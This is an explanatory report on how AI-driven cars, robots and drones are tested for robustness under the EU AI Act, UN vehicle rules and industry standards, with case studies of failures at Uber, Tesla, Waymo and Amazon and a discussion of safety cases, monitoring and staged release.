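| People found, of 50 | 48 | 30 |
| False alarms | 10 | 5 |
| Accuracy over all images | 98.8% | 97.5% |
| Share of people found | 96% | 60% |

If a drop of five points is permitted, the detector passes on accuracy but fails badly on the share of people it finds. Article 15 leaves the choice of measure to the developer.

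It also regulates whole systems, while most research tests single models. Nolte and colleagues conclude that developers must assess each component and then combine the results. A sound assessment must also test the assembled system, because it can fail even when each component performs well. In *Fail2Drive*, for example, a driving model detected a blocked road but still planned to drive on.

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that no general definition can settle such questions. A developer has to state which aspect of performance should hold steady under which perturbations, and both depend on the use, the data and the type of model. A video filter for children should block everything harmful, even if it also blocks some harmless videos. The operator of a shoplifting detector may accept false alarms to miss fewer thieves.

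Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has tried to fill the gap with a non-binding guide, *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025). One of its examples is a program that flags false complaints. The tester takes equal numbers of complaints labelled true and false, changes 5% of the words at random, and checks whether the program still treats them the same way. Changing a word such as "not" may also change the right answer, so somebody has to read the altered texts. The guide defines stability as the degree to which outputs may change in a controlled way, while ISO's draft requires them not to change at all, so two companies could report "stability" and mean different things.

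### Late standards and new dates

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn the Act's general terms into technical specifications. The European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by April 2025. If a product complies with a standard that the Commission has reviewed and cited in the EU's Official Journal, it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the authorities then have the burden of proving that it does not.

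The standards for the AI Act are late, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The first standard written for the Act, EN 18286, followed in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. It covers quality management, meaning how a company organises and documents its work.

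Work on a robustness standard is further behind. In December 2025 AESIA still expected a joint standard on accuracy and robustness, numbered prEN 18229-2. That number now belongs to a standard on transparency, as StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* shows. DIN, the German standards body, lists robustness as a separate fifth part in its own *AI trustworthiness framework*. The start date is 4 August 2026, two days after the requirements for many high-risk systems would have applied under the original timetable. Material from the older draft may shorten the work, but developers still have no harmonised standard for testing robustness.

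CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, went out for comment in May 2026. It has sections on choosing adversarial attacks, what to assume the attacker knows, and acceptance criteria. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the developer may use another and justify the choice in writing. The draft doesn't guarantee protection against all attacks, which is realistic given how many published defences have failed.

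Outsiders have also found it hard to follow who is deciding what. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to be more open about how EU standards for AI are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Even a finished standard may not help much if it has to fit every industry. For example, a fog limit in metres is useful for a program that reads signs but irrelevant to one that reads complaints. Tamponi and colleagues therefore propose adding standards for particular fields, along with a shared collection of tests that developers can update.

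The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the high-risk requirements and cites the late standards as one reason. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The amendments have been in force since 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*.

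A company that sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date may keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements. A significant change to the design ends this exemption. The rule spares companies from retesting old products, but gives them a reason not to improve a design.

For machinery, including many robots, Article 15 will no longer apply directly. The Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also narrows the term "safety component", which helps determine which systems count as high-risk. Software that only makes a robot faster falls outside the term, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that a system still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety.

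Article 15 already did not apply directly to cars. The EU must take the article's requirements into account when it writes vehicle rules, so the tests a car must pass come mainly from vehicle regulation.

### Track tests, road tests and simulators

UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane and let the driver stop watching the road. It first allowed them on motorways at up to 60 kilometres an hour, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130. On a test track, the car must stay in its lane, follow a braking vehicle, stop for an obstacle and cope with another car cutting in.

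For cut-ins, the 2020 text sets an exact limit. If the tested car is closing in at v metres per second, it must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is more than

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds.

The first term comes from braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the 0.35 seconds allow for a delay before full braking. At a speed difference of 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The tested car must therefore avoid a car that cuts in 13 metres ahead, but if the gap is only 10 metres, a collision doesn't by itself mean failure.

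A few such manoeuvres can't represent all the traffic a driverless car will meet. UN guidelines from 2022 therefore combine track tests with simulation, drives on public roads, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring after release. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving in general that takes a similar approach. It requires the manufacturer to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough for a stated use.

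Under the guidelines, a manufacturer that relies on a simulator must show that the simulator is credible. It must document what the simulator can represent, compare its results with physical tests and estimate the remaining uncertainty. The guidelines don't set one permitted error for all simulators, and no single figure would suit every use. An error of 20 centimetres matters far more when a car passes a cyclist than when it follows another car at 50 metres.

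The United States has no general federal process for approving cars before sale. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet federal standards, and the regulator can act if they don't. These standards include fixed tests for particular functions, but none for automated driving as a whole. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for autonomous products. It lists topics the case must address, from sensor faults to pedestrian behaviour, and requires an independent assessment, but it prescribes no particular road test or pass mark.

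China relies more on government approval. In September 2025 its industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for driver assistance, with track tests, road tests and requirements for monitoring the driver. That December it approved two car models for conditional self-driving. One may drive itself in traffic jams at up to 50 kilometres an hour on certain roads in Chongqing, and the other at up to 80 on certain roads in Beijing. These permits make the operational design domain a legal limit, so a car that tests well in Chongqing still needs permission to drive itself in Shanghai.

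### Robots that people work beside

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Its two parts cover the robot itself and its installation in a workplace. If people work within reach of a moving arm, the force and pressure of a possible collision must stay below limits that depend on the part of the body hit. An engineer can check this by letting the arm strike a device that measures both.

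This test works regardless of how the robot's software chooses its movements, but it covers only harm from contact. The simulated robot that brought a toddler a knife could have moved gently enough to pass. Hsu (2026), in *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap*, argues that existing safety frameworks assume deterministic machines in controlled surroundings, whereas newer robots make their own decisions in changing surroundings.

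Cutting the power usually makes a bolted-down arm safe, but a walking robot, such as a humanoid, may fall on someone when it loses power. ISO has begun work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. Testers have to check whether such a robot stops safely, for example on a slope or while carrying a load.

### Fixed tests or a safety case

The UN cut-in limit is a fixed test. Every manufacturer faces the same one, an outside laboratory can repeat it, and the result doesn't depend on how well the manufacturer writes its documentation. A regulator can refuse approval without having to win an argument about the design, and a small authority with a track and a few test dummies can check a large company's claims. This helps considerably when the company knows far more about its product than the regulator does.

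A company can prepare for a test it knows in advance. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. An AI developer can get a similar result without cheating. If engineers keep adjusting a network until it brakes for the test dummy at the test distances, it may learn to rely on features of the dummy that real pedestrians lack. A few passes are also weak statistical evidence, since even ten in a row can't rule out a failure rate of 25%.

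A safety case can deal with dangers that the writers of a fixed test didn't foresee. Its author has to explain why the evidence supports the claim, which reveals assumptions that can't be seen from a pass mark. A carmaker that relies on a fog simulator, for example, must explain why results from simulated fog hold in real fog. The author can also tailor the evidence to a new design, such as a robot that balances on two legs, long before a committee agrees on a standard test.

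The weakness of a safety case is that its author usually wants to conclude that the system is safe. A British military Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review of 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the document was full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people who should have checked the work also failed to do so properly.

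Independent review reduces this risk if the reviewer has the skill, time and authority to reject a case. Under the AI Act, many developers will assess their own systems. Among the areas of use the Act lists, only biometric systems can currently require assessment by an outside body. Until a robustness standard exists, a company that makes hiring software can therefore choose the perturbations, set the threshold and judge the result itself.

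Regulators can use safety cases and tests to check each other. A manufacturer might claim in its safety case that a car handles every cut-in above a stated gap, at all speeds up to a stated limit. The regulator could then draw test points at random from that range, without telling the manufacturer which ones. If the car fails at 5% of the points, 20 tests have a 64% chance of including at least one failure, and 60 tests have a 95% chance. The manufacturer can prepare for such a test only by making the car work across the whole range. The regulator still needs someone who can tell whether the range leaves out anything important, such as rain.

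## Failures after release and what testing had missed

Accident investigators can obtain a company's logs and reconstruct a failure second by second, so their findings often show what a test programme missed. The gap may be an untested condition, a rare combination of familiar conditions, a sensor's limits, a misleading simulation, or human behaviour that nobody had modelled.

### The crossing in Tempe

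On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving at about 45 miles an hour, with an employee behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the car's record of the approach in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

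| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |

The software predicted movement partly from the label, since a vehicle in a lane usually drives along it, and partly from the object's earlier positions. Whenever the label changed, the software ignored those positions and treated the woman as a new object. None of the predictions in the table put her in the car's path. To predict that she would cross away from a crosswalk, the software had to keep labelling her as a pedestrian, and it never did.

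Uber had also limited how hard and how suddenly the software could brake. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from that speed, so it had to start braking 2.1 seconds before reaching her. When the software detected an emergency, it waited a second before braking, because Uber was worried about false alarms.

The employee was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of its operators as contributing factors. In the preceding months, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. It had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

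Uber knew that pedestrians crossed away from crosswalks. Its operators met them routinely and trained with motorised dummies on a closed course. The NTSB's description of the software doesn't show whether Uber had tested it on a pedestrian whose label kept changing. A stability test on consecutive images could have revealed the changing labels, but not that each change discarded the pedestrian's movement history. Finding that out required testing the whole chain from camera to brakes. Uber had also relied on operators to stay alert through long stretches in which nothing went wrong.

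### Teslas in glare and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. In 2021 Tesla began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone, and it added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration examined nine crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal, in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash.

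Glare and airborne dust limit the sensor, but the more serious gap is that the system didn't recognise them in time. NHTSA (2026) has extended the inquiry to an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. The public record doesn't show what Tesla had tested before release. In July, NHTSA was still asking for test results, including the distances at which FSD detects objects in fog, smoke and glare, and for a list of the conditions FSD can't recognise (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

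### A software update and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped for such buses but drove on too early. Waymo explained the fault in a report to the regulator, NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included a feature that kept the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was blocking the bus, and the older feature made the car drive on.

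The fault therefore came from a combination of two functions, and separate tests of each could have missed it. The recall report doesn't list the tests that the August release had passed. Waymo began using the release widely in mid-September and recorded the first known incident on 22 September. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. By then the fault had led to 12 traffic citations but no collisions.

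The update didn't end the problem. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms (NTSB, preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). Five other vehicles passed the bus, some before the assistant replied. A test of the driving software alone couldn't have revealed the assistant's mistake.

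In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the update was adequate. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said the update was complete.

### Closed freeway lanes and deep water

In April 2026 six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added more precautions. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo explained that its software could fail to recognise a construction zone or give too much priority to avoiding other hazards. It restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

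In November, California barred Waymo from its freeways because the company's vehicles had repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo halted freeway service nationwide and filed another recall over closed lanes, but was still working on a remedy. That month's recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

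Roadworks are common, but their layouts vary widely. The recall report doesn't show which layouts Waymo had tested. The clusters of five and seven cars also show that miles driven by one fleet aren't independent trials.

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car on a flooded road detected water that might have been too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Testing had not checked whether the car would stop after detecting such water, and a test of detection alone would not have revealed the fault.

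### Delivery drones in the rain

In December 2024, two Amazon delivery drones crashed in Oregon during test flights in rain. Their lidar gave false altitude readings, so the software registered the drones as landed and cut power to the motors in mid-air. A recent software change had made the lidar more prone to such readings. The drones also lacked the switches that an earlier model had on its underside to confirm contact with the ground.

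The cause was a combination of rain, a software change and the lack of an independent check. Amazon had started delivering parcels with this model the month before, so it found the fault after release, though on a test range. Public accounts don't show how much the new software had been tested in rain before these flights.

Investigators have not blamed any of these failures on a misleading simulation. This is weak evidence that the simulations were accurate, because public records contain little about the simulated tests companies ran before release.

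### Detecting unfamiliar input

A system could avoid some of these failures if it detected that its input was unlike anything in its tests. The simplest detectors raise an alarm when the network's confidence is low, but a network can be wrong even when its confidence is high. Others measure how much the network's internal activity differs from its activity on the training data, or check the sensor directly for blur and glare.

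False alarms are a serious difficulty because most of the input is ordinary. Suppose one ten-second stretch of driving in 10,000 contains something unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of those stretches and 5% of the ordinary ones. In a million stretches, or about 2,800 hours, it catches 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raises about 50,000 false alarms, or 18 an hour. That is far too many for a car that brakes or calls for help each time. To average one false alarm every ten hours, the detector could flag only one ordinary stretch in 3,600, and such a strict threshold will usually miss more of the unfamiliar ones. Uber made a similar trade-off when it delayed emergency braking.

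The Tesla inquiry provides some evidence from real roads. Tesla began developing an improved detector in June 2024. According to NHTSA, Tesla's own analysis found that the improved version might have affected three of the nine crashes. These figures don't give a detection rate, because the inquiry covered crashes and not the drives on which a warning came in time. To calculate a rate, Tesla would have to sample drives in fog, dust and glare, whether or not they ended in a crash, and count the timely warnings.

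A system must also respond safely after it detects a problem. The car on the flooded road detected the hazard but had no adequate response, and the car in Austin requested help but got the wrong answer. Testers therefore need to measure how often the whole sequence succeeds, from detection to a safe stop.

### Tracking gradual change

A detector that examines one input at a time can miss gradual changes. For example, a fleet may start driving more at night, although no single night image is unusual. If the share of night driving rose from a fifth to a half, the overall accuracy of the sign reader that did worse at night would fall from 95% to 92%.

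An operator can track the share of night images without knowing the right labels. To confirm that accuracy has fallen, it has to label a random sample of recent images. A sample of about 480 gives it roughly an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 95% to 92%. The sample must be random because images saved after crashes or complaints would make the system look worse than it is. Under ISO's draft, the frequency of such checks depends on the level of risk, so a driverless car would need them more often than a photo album.

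### Restricting and staging the release

When a company finds a fault it can't yet fix, it can shrink the operational design domain. On the day of the flood incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This was much quicker than developing and testing new software. Such restrictions work best for hazards the company can predict from a forecast or a map. If a road crew closes a lane without notice, the company has no time to change the map.

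Companies can also limit the harm from unknown faults by releasing a system in stages. An engineer interviewed by Song and colleagues described release phases with mileage targets. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week, and a new version has a fault that appears once in 100,000 miles. If 5% of the cars get the new version first, they drive 200,000 miles in a week and have an 86% chance of revealing the fault, with two incidents on average. Releasing it to every car would produce about 40 incidents that week. But if the fault appears only once in a million miles, the first 5% of cars have an 18% chance of revealing it within the week.

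California requires companies to test a new service with a safety driver, then without one, before they can apply for general deployment. For light vehicles, each test phase takes at least 50,000 miles, according to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026). By the 3/p rule, 50,000 miles without an injury show only that the injury rate is below 60 per million miles, which is nearly 80 times the human rate of reported injuries. Meeting the requirement therefore can't establish that a car is as safe as a human driver, though the testing can expose an unreliable car.

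Few companies have got far through these stages. According to the California State Assembly, thirty-six hold permits to test with a driver, and six have received permits to test without one. A company also needs approval before it extends its service to a new area, as the state's utilities commission explained in a letter about Waymo (CPUC, 2026).

### Incident reports and regression tests

Monitoring depends on someone noticing and recording the failure. NHTSA opened its first school-bus inquiry after finding a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta, although Waymo's own monitoring had also detected the problem. Tesla reported a fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA in June 2024 and began improving its detector the next day. NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting. A low number of reported crashes can therefore mean either that a system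 is safe or that its maker is missing crashes.

Engineers also need enough data to reproduce the failure. One interviewee told Song and colleagues that complete logs can be hard to obtain from vehicles in other regions, and laws on moving data across borders can make this harder.

Engineers can turn a reproducible failure into a regression test, which they run on every later version to check that the fault hasn't returned. After the Tempe crash, Uber recreated the woman's movements in simulation. Its newer software kept an object's movement history when its label changed. In the simulation, the software identified her as a pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, which prevented the crash.

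A regression test that exactly reproduces one crash is narrow. Waymo's cars entered construction zones past ramp signs in Phoenix and between cones in the Bay Area, so a test built only from the first group of incidents might have missed the second. A better test varies the signs, cone spacing, lighting and surrounding traffic. Engineers can also withhold some variants from the people developing the fix, to check that it works beyond the examples they used. A school-bus test should run until the bus leaves and include the remote assistant, since both the planner and the assistant have made the car set off too soon.

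ISO describes using field failures to identify kinds of perturbation missing from the original list. This is the main way to find conditions that the test designers didn't imagine, but each is added to the list only after a failure.

### Testing on the public

Public roads present conditions that no laboratory contains, so release with close monitoring can be seen as the last stage of testing. The school-bus fault supports this view, since it appeared within about a week of wide release, after any earlier tests had missed it. A fault that appears once in 500,000 miles would show up about eight times a week in a fleet driving 4 million miles a week, but less than once a week on average in a hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Public roads also include real children, police officers and road crews, whose behaviour is hard to script. In one recent case, a Waymo car was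 following a police officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed.

If driverless cars injure fewer people than human drivers, as Waymo's record indicates, a long delay in deploying them also leaves people exposed to the more dangerous drivers. Human drivers break school-bus laws an estimated 42 million times a year, according to Education Week (2026). Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so that is roughly 14 violations per million miles. Waymo's 12 citations can't be compared directly with that estimate, because police and cameras catch only some violations.

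The main objection is that some of the people put at risk never chose to be. A passenger chooses to get into a driverless car and its operator profits from the ride, but a child crossing to a school bus has no say and gains nothing from it. The Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* reports that in January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica braked from 17 miles an hour but still hit a student who had crossed quickly between queued cars. She walked to the kerb on her own. A human driver might have hit her too, and federal investigators haven't finished their work, but neither she nor her parents had agreed to take part in a test.

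The school district in Austin asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law. In its reply, quoted in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo cited a rate of injury crashes with pedestrians 12 times lower than human drivers', and announced the recall. That record is a good reason to let the service continue in general, but a weaker reason to keep driving past schools at the busiest times with a known fault, because a pause of a few hours a day would have removed much of the risk and reduced the overall benefit only a little.

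Release is defensible as a form of testing when there is already strong evidence that the system is safe, and the remaining faults are too rare or too dependent on real people to find elsewhere. The operator should also decide in advance which failures will lead it to stop or restrict the service, and an outside body should be able to check the incident data. Uber's test in Tempe fell well short of this. Its software couldn't reliably predict an ordinary pedestrian's path, and its main protection was one person whom the company seldom checked. The NTSB also criticised Arizona for insufficient oversight of such tests. A closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle could have exposed the fault without putting a pedestrian at risk.
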